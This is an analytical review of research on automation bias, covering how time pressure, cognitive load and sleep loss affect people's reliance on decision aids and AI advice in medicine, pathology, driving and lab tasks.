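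Students seem to have spent about a minute reading the reference whether they had three medicines to check or eight, although nothing prevented them from taking longer. They spent 33.6% of their time in the reference in low-complexity cases and 19.5% in high-complexity cases. Applied to the median times, these percentages come to about 55 and 63 seconds. This calculation is rough because the percentages cover only cases in which the student opened the reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that students were managing the extra work, and they see the overall pattern as support for the cognitive miser explanation. The pattern also fits the cost-benefit version, since a student might decide that a minute of checking is enough for any case.

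Overload explains the results less well. The students had no competing tasks, and in a separate analysis of the same experiment, those who made omission errors experienced less cognitive load than those who didn't.

### Missed cancers on mammograms

Radiology allows a similar test with experienced professionals. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may show cancer, and the person reading the image decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In a study, reading mammograms is that person's only task, and they can check the software's marks independently by looking at the images.

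Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British mammogram readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many that the software missed. It had placed no mark on nine of the cancers and had marked only the wrong areas on another eleven. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial in which it had performed much better, and the researchers didn't tell them that this set was different. Another 19 readers later saw the same cases without marks. The paper describes no time limit or other task.

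Readers with the software recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 46%. When the researchers removed six cancers that experienced readers judged probably undetectable, the figures rose to 33% and 54%, still a gap of 21 points. For cancers with marks in the wrong place, the gap was 12 points after the same correction.

The main weakness is that readers weren't assigned to groups at random, because the researchers added the unaided group only after the first results had surprised them. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly than unaided readers did (81% against 90%), and fewer healthy women. Chance may explain the difference on marked cancers, but together these results suggest that the aided group was more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance, rather than the missing marks, could explain part of the gap on unmarked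 cancers.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) addresses this problem with a later analysis of records from the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had seen every case twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least a week apart. For the 45 cancers that weren't obvious to everyone, the readers made 1,450 recalls with the marks and 1,438 without them, out of 2,142 readings in each condition. They were equally willing to recall in both conditions. But they were less likely to detect a cancerous feature within an image if the software had left it unmarked, and more likely to call a harmless feature cancer if the software had marked it. The benefits of correct marks hid the harm from missing ones in the totals.

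This gives better evidence than the 2004 comparison did that the marks themselves influenced what readers saw. It also shows how an aid can cause errors even when a trial finds no average effect on accuracy.

Alberdi and his colleagues offered two explanations of the missed cancers in 2004. Readers may have looked less carefully at images without marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance that it was harmless. The second response would have been reasonable, because the software marked most images of healthy breasts, at an average of about two marks per case, so an image with no marks was informative. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, whereas this one contained nine.

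#### Newer systems

Omission errors have also been found in people using modern AI systems. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues with 60 mammograms, including 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases in which it raised a false alarm. Readers recognised 71% of the missed cancers without the AI and 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team, describes the readers as highly experienced. The ten readers came from the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years in the job. The study had a paired design and recorded their eye movements.

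Eye-tracking measured search directly. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers attribute the undetected cancers to this reduced search, but a drop of about 6% in fixation rate seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them, which would fit Alberdi's second explanation.

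The AI's false alarms did not produce commission errors in this study. Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. It's odd that a false alarm would make readers less likely to raise one. They may have recalled fewer women overall when they had the AI, which would also explain some of the missed cancers. Or they may have known that the AI often raised false alarms and examined its marks with more suspicion.

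An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported by Inside Precision Medicine, found that experienced radiologists follow wrong advice when it concerns a classification. Participants scored mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested score that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from almost 80% to less than 20%. These differences show how strongly the suggestions influenced people, but not how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. If the experienced group's unaided accuracy were 65%, for example, bad advice would have lowered it by about 20 points and good advice would have raised it by about 17.

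### Physicians with a language model

The same problem affects one of the first randomised trials of wrong advice from a language model, which NEJM Clinician summarises. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could choose whether to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for half of the physicians and gave the others suggestions without errors. Because the errors were planted, the result doesn't depend on how often GPT-4o, now an old model, would have made them.

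The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. According to a newsletter by Patel, they averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and the errors affected three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the affected cases would be about 23 percentage points.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received flawed AI advice with physicians who received error-free advice. No group worked without the model, so the trial can't establish how much of the difference in scores is harm from the bad advice. A physician who ignored the model completely would also have scored lower than one who benefited from good suggestions, and that wouldn't be automation bias. The trial does show that physicians who had taken a course on AI and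 were free not to consult the model still did worse when its advice contained errors. It is much weaker evidence that they gave up correct ideas of their own.

The researchers also did not set out to remove pressure. The Veeva registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes a naturalistic design relevant to clinical work in which mounting cognitive demands may affect the quality of decisions. Six diagnoses in a row, each with a written justification to assess, may tire even someone with nothing else to do.

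### Which of these tasks were undemanding?

A study can support the claim that automation bias persists without pressure only if people had no other task, could take their time, and faced the same problems without an aid. The studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Other tasks | Pace | Comparison without an aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing, 2017 and 2019 | None in the uninterrupted cases | No time limit | Yes, with the same students |
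| Mammograms, 2004 | None described | No limit described | Yes, but with different readers |
| Mammograms, 2008 | None described | No limit described | Yes, with the same readers |
| Mammograms, 2026 | None described | Unclear | Yes, in a paired design |
| Scoring mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | None described | Unclear | No, only good against bad advice |
| Physicians with GPT-4o | None described | Unclear | No, only good against bad advice |
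| Programmers with a coding agent (Dissanayake and colleagues) | None | Participants chose when to stop | No |

Only the prescribing experiment clearly meets all three. The 2008 mammography analysis comes close, but radiologists who may take as long as they like don't necessarily slow down. In a 2025 study that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports, twelve radiologists spent about 30 seconds on a mammogram whether or not they had an AI. They read thousands of images a year, and a research session probably doesn't change the habit. (The unchanged reading time is also a small point against the idea that people use such aids to get through the work faster.)

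The prescribing experiment refutes the strong claim that people show automation bias only when they have competing tasks or a deadline. It doesn't show that the students found the work easy, since matching a patient's history against several pages of drug information can be demanding for someone with little prescribing experience.

Fatigue is a less likely cause. Judging by the median times, most students finished the nine cases in well under an hour, although the researchers didn't report whether anyone arrived tired.

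Even without a deadline, the students also had little reason to check every medicine, because checking would have taken longer and earned them nothing extra. They received two cinema vouchers and a certificate for taking part, and the patients were fictional, so errors harmed no one. Doctors have stronger reasons to check but usually less time, so the size of the bias among these students is a poor guide to its size on a hospital ward.

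## Does adding or removing time pressure change how much people rely on the aid?

The medical students in the prescribing experiment followed wrong alerts even though they had no deadline. They didn't do the same cases with a deadline, so the experiment can't show how much difference one would have made. Other researchers have varied the deadline, and several found that people rely on an aid more when time is short, while a few found no difference. In the experiments that measured responses to wrong advice directly, people still followed a good deal of it when they had a longer deadline or none.

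### Two questions about pressure

Time pressure could make people rely more on the aid, even if they still sometimes follow wrong advice when they have plenty of time. It would then be a moderating factor, which makes automation bias stronger or weaker, but not a necessary condition for the bias to occur.

The invented figures below show how. They cover four groups of 100 people who all answer a question the aid gets wrong. Two groups see its advice and two don't.

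| | Wrong answers without the advice | Wrong answers with the advice | Errors that the advice adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Short deadline | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The deadline raises the number of errors that the advice adds from 25 to 40, so pressure increases reliance on wrong advice. But pressure isn't necessary for that reliance, because the advice still adds 25 errors when there is no deadline. The groups without advice matter because people in a hurry also make more mistakes by themselves. A researcher who compared only the aided groups would find 25 extra errors under pressure and might attribute all of them to the advice, although haste alone accounts for ten.

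Evidence that time pressure increases reliance does little to distinguish the overload and cost-benefit versions. Overload predicts the increase because a deadline takes up attention, and cost-benefit predicts it because a deadline gives people more reason to save the time checking takes.

### A chatbot that gives wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants got seven puzzles and could consult a chatbot on most of them. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

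In one experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. The deadline didn't increase reliance on the chatbot, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with the deadline and 53.9% without it. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the deadline and 74.6% without. The deadline was short enough to hurt performance, since it cut the share of right answers on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%.

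These acceptance rates exaggerate the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves. Someone who already had ten cents in mind would count as following it. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem. In an earlier experiment with 359 people and no deadline, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned access to the chatbot. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access, including the many who didn't open the chatbot, solved only 31.5% of the puzzles it got wrong. Wrong advice therefore caused errors without any time pressure.

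Time pressure didn't increase the harm from wrong chatbot answers either. Pooling their three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that the deadline lowered accuracy by about the same amount when people had no chatbot (13.5 percentage points) as when the chatbot was wrong (11.3 points).

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The result was similar among experts doing a task closer to their daily work. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later while shown an AI's estimate. Each time, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and half had no time limit.

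The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one method of DNA sequencing requires. They then counted how often an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 19 of the 280 aided estimates with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it, or about 7% in each condition.

That 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 280 estimates include those where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway. The 19 cases are also too few to show that the countdown made no difference. By a rough calculation, the true rates with and without it could differ by about four percentage points in either direction.

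The countdown did affect how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate. The researchers calculated the weight that each expert gave to it:

weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Here "first" is the expert's unaided estimate, "AI" is the AI's estimate and "final" is the expert's aided estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 40% gave the AI a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, reports an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

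When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is thin, since each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely.

### An experiment in which pressure increased over-reliance

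Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a clearer effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as agreeing with an inferior or wrong recommendation. To create pressure, they put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for each alien, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

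In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle over-relied on it 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed, so the blocks without timers were a poor comparison. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked either with timers or without them the whole time. Among those who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, over-reliance was significantly higher with timers.

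The second experiment is good evidence that time pressure can change the strength of automation bias. The 51% in the first experiment suggests that the bias can occur without time pressure, though some people would have chosen the same medicines without the AI. The people without timers were also under some pressure, because they had to treat as many aliens as possible in a fixed time and the best performer in each condition won a bonus. A long check could leave them too little time to treat another alien.

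### When relying more is an improvement

Many experiments on deadlines measure how often people agree with an aid, whether or not it is right, but agreeing more often with a reliable aid is not in itself bias. If an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, someone who accepts all of its advice makes five errors, while someone who catches two of its mistakes but overrides ten correct recommendations makes thirteen. Overriding correct advice is called under-reliance, and it can cause more errors than automation bias.

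Rice and Keller (2009) found that people who had enough time under-relied on a highly reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the experiment: these people tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. When Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the target was to find, time pressure helped less with easy targets. This makes sense, because people need an aid less when they can easily find the target themselves.

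Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people detect targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

Under-reliance is hard to explain with the strict miser version, because a person who always took the shortcut would accept a good aid's answer instead of overriding it. It is easier to explain with the cost-benefit version, since people with time to spare may think their own judgement is worth the effort, even if they are mistaken.

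Relying more on an aid can also be a sensible response to a deadline. If a person and an aid make independent errors of the same typical size, the best estimate is the average of their answers. If haste then increases the person's average squared error by half, the best weight for the aid rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the countdown, the pathologists' own estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 13.6 without it, so some of the extra weight they gave the AI may have been justified.

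#### Matching faces and screening luggage

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that the same people relied too little on the aid and also sometimes accepted its wrong advice. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

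After ten seconds with each pair, people got 79.8% of their final answers right, or about 21 out of 26. The system was wrong on two of the 26 pairs, so at least three of people's five or so errors came from rejecting correct advice. Copying the system every time would have given 24 correct answers.

People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs they had seen for two seconds and on 14.8% of those they had seen for ten. This needn't mean that haste made them more trusting, because their first answers were worse after a shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more opportunities to switch. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 44% in relative terms after two seconds and by 31% after ten. With only two system errors in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but wrong advice clearly reduced accuracy even after ten seconds.

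Pressure doesn't always make people use a good aid better. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as a case in which people relied on an aid less when time was short. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray of a piece of luggage. Some worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. Rieger and Manzey ran two experiments:

- In the first, the advice came before people inspected the X-ray. The shorter time made them do worse whether or not they had an aid.
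- In the second, the advice came after the inspection. The shorter time harmed only the people without an aid, perhaps because the others could use the advice to correct mistakes they had made in haste.

Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This conflicts with Rice and Keller, who found a benefit from time pressure. The tasks and time limits differed, so it isn't clear which explains the conflict.

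Agreement is also weak evidence of how people reach their answers. Hua and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a study of medical X-rays, in which people searched the images less when they had an aid and were under greater time pressure. Time pressure hurt their performance less when the aid was highly reliable, but people who search less have less chance of noticing when the aid is wrong.

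### Why a long deadline is not self-pacing

An experiment that compares a short deadline with a longer one can show whether time pressure changes how much people rely on the aid, but not what they do when they decide for themselves how long to spend. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, neither a 12-second limit nor a 25-second limit allows one, so errors under both are little evidence of how people behave when they have time to finish checking. A fixed limit also gives easy and difficult cases the same time, whereas people who set their own pace can move quickly through the easy ones and spend longer on the difficult ones.

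In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. With a limit of 12 seconds instead of 25, people used the aid less accurately, caught fewer of its errors and reported a higher workload. Showing them more of the basis for the aid's advice improved accuracy but didn't offset the effect of the shorter limit, perhaps because the extra information also takes time to read. The rise in workload fits the overload version of the effort-saving explanation, but the experiment can't show whether the errors people still made with 25 seconds would have disappeared without a limit.

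In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build web applications within either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers used a language model to estimate which steps each developer would have needed without AI, then calculated the share that AI had saved, which was 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four. Both groups had a time limit, so the study compares tighter and looser limits, not the presence and absence of one.

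The developers delegated more work when they had less time, but these figures don't show whether they accepted more errors, because the researchers didn't separate good output from bad. Padmakumar and colleagues also treated it as established that pressure increases reliance, and used the comparison to test whether their new measure could detect the increase. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the effect than an experiment designed to test for it.

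The slower conditions in all these experiments gave people different kinds of freedom:

| Experiment | More pressure | Less pressure | Could people set their own pace with less pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage (Rieger and Manzey) | 4.5 seconds | 9 seconds | No |
| Faces (Hua and colleagues) | 2 or 5 seconds | 10 seconds | Only when answering, after the faces had disappeared |
| Uncrewed vehicles (Tatasciore and Loft) | 12 seconds | 25 seconds | No |
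| Programming (Padmakumar and colleagues) | 1 hour | 4 hours | Only within the four hours |
| Alien medicines (Swaroop and colleagues) | Timers on the screen | No timers | For each puzzle, but not for the session |
| Tumour cells (Rosbach and colleagues) | 10 seconds | No limit | Yes |
| Puzzles with a chatbot (Shaw and Nave) | 30 seconds | No limit | Yes |

Only the last two compare a deadline with genuine self-pacing, and in both, people followed wrong advice about as often without the deadline as with it. They may not have used the extra time to check the advice. Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily help either. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people took longer to decide when the stakes were higher, yet tended to defer to a wrong AI more often.

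Time pressure can't explain the errors that the pathologists and the puzzle-solvers made when they had no deadline. The tasks may still have overloaded them, since both require concentration.

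## Do mental load and tiredness make people rely on the aid more?

A task without a deadline can still overload the person doing it. To test the overload explanation properly, researchers have to measure people's mental load, increase it or tire them out, and then see whether they rely on the aid more. Two of the most direct results are the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Medical students who missed prescribing errors reported less mental load than those who caught them, and engineering students who had been awake for more than 20 hours followed a wrong diagnosis less often than rested ones. Both results have serious limits, and other experiments suggest that load matters in some conditions.

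### Students who missed errors reported less load

The experiment in which medical students prescribed drugs with faulty alerts also measured cognitive load. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed those measurements in 2018 to find out whether high load causes automation bias. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises their findings that students found the long cases significantly more demanding than the short ones, but that those who made omission errors experienced significantly less load than those who didn't.

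Both findings can be true because one compares cases and the other compares students. Similarly, a steeper hill leaves every walker more out of breath, but those who give up halfway may be less out of breath than those who reach the top.

Lyell and his colleagues concluded that the students who missed the dangerous medicine had put too little mental effort into the task, as the miser version predicts. If the overload version were right, those students should have been under the most strain.

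The same pattern appeared, though to a lesser extent, when students had no alerts, so the aid can't be the only cause of low effort. Some students may have worked less hard throughout, or known less about the drugs.

The result is also only a correlation, and the cause could run in the opposite direction. A student who has never heard of a drug interaction sees nothing to worry about, finishes the case easily and rates it as undemanding. The student's ignorance then explains both the error and the low rating. To show that low effort causes the errors, researchers would have to vary how much effort people make.

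Commission errors are harder for the miser version to explain. Students who followed false alerts reported about as much load as those who overrode them, even though following an alert is as much of a shortcut as ignoring a medicine that triggers no alert. One possible reason is that alerts interrupted all the students, who had to either remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it. They didn't have to do anything when an alert was missing.

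### Giving people more to think about

The prescribing experiment also varied mental load directly by interrupting students with a dose calculation during some of the short cases. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the interruptions had no significant effect on either kind of error.

Taken at face value, the wrong alerts raised the omission error rate by 33 percentage points when students were not interrupted, but by only about 25 when they were, because interrupted students already missed more of the dangerous medicines without alerts. The overload version predicts that interruption would make the wrong alerts add more errors.

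However, this comparison is uneven because the researchers left out students who never triggered the interruption. They excluded 36 of the 120 students from the interrupted cases without alerts, but only four from those with wrong alerts.

The interruption was also a mild form of load. Students had to finish the calculation before they could return to the case, so they never did both at once. A pilot tracking a target has no such break, and in the 1993 gauge experiments, continuous extra work made people miss automation failures. The prescribing researchers accept that more demanding competing tasks might have changed their result.

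A stronger test would have people make the same judgements with and without an aid, and with and without a continuous second task.

Extra work might also affect reliance more gradually. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busier people might stop keeping track of how often the automation is right and rely on their earlier impression of it. They would then be slow to notice if a good aid became a bad one. The paper's experiment didn't test this, because participants' only task was to classify vessels with automated help.

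#### Harder problems and harder advice

Some researchers vary the difficulty of the problem instead of adding a second task. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with an automated aid. When the shapes were hard to classify, people asked for the aid's help more often and it influenced them more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that people without expertise also tend to rely more on AI advice as tasks become more complex. It adds that many studies of reliance ignore task difficulty.

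These results fit the overload version, but they could also arise because people are less likely to solve a hard problem alone. Relying more on the aid can then be sensible even for someone with attention to spare, as it can be under a deadline.

Difficulty can either increase or decrease how much people rely on an aid. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who find a problem hard may depend on automation even when they would do better alone. It cites Wickens and Dixon, who compared this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". But automation also makes more mistakes on hard problems. When people can see those mistakes, as with an obvious false alarm, they may lose trust in the aid and rely on it less.

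Advice can itself add to mental load. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which examines AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice, cites research in which people took less of an algorithm's advice when the advice was harder to process. It also cites research on clinicians who received so many recommendations that they accepted far fewer of them.

This result is the opposite of what the overload version predicts if overload always makes people rely on the aid. It is still compatible with an effort-saving explanation, because following advice isn't always the easiest response. A doctor who gets fifty alerts in a morning may save the most effort by dismissing them unread. In the prescribing experiment, students had to give a reason to override an alert but could accept it by removing the medicine, so accepting was easier. An effort-saving account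 therefore has to specify which response takes less effort before it can predict whether load will increase reliance.

### Working after a night without sleep

Tiredness should be a good test of the overload version, because tired people have less attention to spare. In 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, published an experiment on how sleep loss affects people's use of a decision aid.

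Their participants were 32 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. The system ran automatically until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. An alarm then went off, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. In some blocks, an aid offered a diagnosis, which students could check by opening gauges and graphs that each stayed visible for ten seconds. For half of the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed it, but this didn't affect how much they checked or how often they followed the wrong diagnosis.

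The students also had two smaller jobs. They recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon, which appeared about twice a minute, to confirm a communication link. They had trained for four hours and passed a skills test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions, then gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second. Half the students therefore encountered its first mistake during the day and half at night.

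| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the readings needed for a full check that students opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The first three rows compare the same 32 students in both sessions, while the last compares two groups of 16. Tired students checked more, and fewer of them followed the wrong diagnosis. They also rated their workload and effort higher at night, so they didn't find the extra checks easy.

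In the daytime, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to test it, and the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less over the preceding blocks, while the nine had stayed careful.

#### Why tired people might check more

Reichenbach and her colleagues explained their results with the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey proposed in 1997. In this model, people who are tired or stressed make more effort to protect the goals that matter most to them and let less important goals slip. A tired driver may stop talking and turn off the radio to concentrate on the road.

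The night session broadly fits this description. Students made more effort and still diagnosed faults as accurately as during the day. But they became slower at clicking the communication icon as the night went on, even when the aid was helping them.

The model did not clearly predict the extra checking, though. In earlier studies by Hockey and others, people who had lost a night's sleep chose less demanding strategies and gathered less information. Relying on the aid would have been another way to cope, and Reichenbach and her colleagues had thought it likely. They later concluded that the students had realised they were more likely to make mistakes and had taken more care. Because the model can explain either outcome, the result gives it only modest support.

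They also suggested that students may have used the checks to stay awake. If so, tiredness might lead to more checking only in fairly quiet jobs, where people need something to keep them awake.

The cost-benefit version implies that tired people should check less, because Dzindolet and colleagues listed fatigue among the costs of doing the work oneself. Knowing that they are likely to make mistakes doesn't obviously change that, because their checks are less reliable too, which is a reason to leave the decision to the aid. But if checking also keeps tired people awake, it has a benefit for them that rested people don't get. The cost-benefit version can then explain the result, although nobody derived that prediction from it beforehand.

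The strict version of the cognitive miser explanation fits the evidence less well. If people take every shortcut on offer, tired people should rely on the aid at least as often as rested people do.

#### How much the experiment can show

Each student met only one wrong diagnosis, and the groups were small. If tiredness made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven errors out of 16 against one out of 16 would occur about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). If one more tired student had followed the wrong diagnosis, the figure would have been about 11%.

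The two groups also differed in their earlier experience with the aid. The students who encountered its mistake during the day had first used it while short of sleep, when people checked it most carefully. They had found it right every time, which may have made them trust it more a week later.

The comparison of how much students checked is more reliable because it covers both sessions for all of them. Sleepy people might take longer to order a repair because they read more slowly, but slow reading can't explain why they opened more readings. The difference was small, though, because students already opened 92% of the readings during the day.

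Every student also had the carbon dioxide and communication tasks to do, so the experiment can't show how tiredness affects people with only one task. For the same reason, the seven daytime errors don't show that people follow wrong advice when nothing competes for their attention. The students were also volunteers, paid €150 to stay up for a single night. Someone on a third week of night shifts may not be able or willing to make the same extra effort.

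### A partial replication at five in the morning

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same life-support simulation to test whether time of day has this effect without sleep loss. Some of their 49 participants worked at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, as expected from the Berlin result.

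When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the early group also took more steps to check it than they had for a correct one, while the afternoon group treated it just like a correct one. This difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

The additional checking didn't prevent errors. On average, 89% of repairs were correct when the aid was right, but only 17% were correct when it was wrong for the first time, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. When participants later had to diagnose a fault without the aid, 66% of repairs were correct. The wrong advice therefore seems to have caused the drop to 17%, although participants may have done better later partly because they had just seen the aid fail.

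Limited training may explain why the morning group's checks helped so little. The group had learned the simulation from slides in 30 to 40 minutes and practised for five minutes, whereas the Berlin students had trained for four hours and passed a test. The morning group may therefore have opened the right graphs without being able to interpret them. Getting up early is also a milder strain than staying awake all night, and Clegg and colleagues thought their manipulation might have been too weak to affect performance much.

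One result from the same study does fit the overload version. In a different simulation, without a decision aid, participants did four tasks at once. They noticed a red warning light 85% of the time in the afternoon but only 64% at 5 a.m. The drop appeared only when one of the other tasks, tracking a target, was difficult. People in an earlier study had rated watching for such signals as boring and unimportant.

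Hockey's model would explain this as tired people giving up a low-priority job. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, checking the diagnosis was part of the main job. Tiredness may therefore increase reliance on an aid when checking it is less urgent than other tasks, and reduce reliance when checking is central to the work. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither varied how important checking was.

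### Can attention shrink when there is too little to do?

People with very little to do might instead make errors because they have less attention available. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed that the limit on attention falls when demand is low, which they call malleable attentional resources theory. Most theories treat that limit as fixed, so that performance suffers when a task demands more than the limit.

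To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a driver who is steering can handle ten units of demand, so the driver can cope with an emergency that requires seven. After the car takes over the steering, the driver's capacity shrinks to five, and the same emergency is too much. The driver did not decide to save effort and had nothing else to do, but still had too little attention when the automation failed.

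*Staying in Control* (Young, 2024) distinguishes underload from complacency. Complacent people believe that a system is so reliable that they needn't watch it carefully, while underloaded people may be trying to watch it with less attention than they normally have. An observer would see the same thing in both cases, a failure that nobody noticed.

To measure the shrinkage, Young and Stanton asked people in a driving simulator to judge whether two rotated figures were the same whenever they had attention to spare. They compared how many answers people gave with how long they looked at the figures. If people give fewer answers in the same looking time when the car does more of the driving, Young and Stanton infer that the drivers' capacity has fallen. They report that it falls within the first minute, which surprised them.

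However, drivers may answer more slowly simply because they have plenty of time and no reason to hurry over the figures. The measure doesn't clearly separate people who have less attention from people who are using less of it, and the miser version could explain the second group.

Young also describes an experiment in which the car in front slowed down and the automation failed to brake. Experienced drivers responded better than less experienced ones, which Young attributes to a braking reflex that no longer needs much attention. That is plausible, but the result is better evidence that practice helps than that capacity shrinks. Much of the direct support for the theory also comes from the people who proposed it. *I thought you were driving!*, a chapter of Young and Stanton's book on automated driving, presents this kind of test as the culmination of their experiments.

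Young and Stanton also count Bailey and Scerbo's work on reliable automation as support, but its participants were flying by hand as well, so they had plenty to do. Their trouble with the more demanding displays fits ordinary overload at least as well.

Partial automation may not reduce drivers' workload. Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving. If demand stays the same, the theory gives no reason to expect capacity to shrink.

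*In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) raises the further difficulty that the theory, and perhaps the whole problem of underload, may apply only to automation. If low demand were enough to shrink attention, easy manual work should shrink it too. Young's later article suggests that it might not, because even easy manual tasks usually keep people actively involved. But then the cause would be a lack of involvement, not low demand itself.

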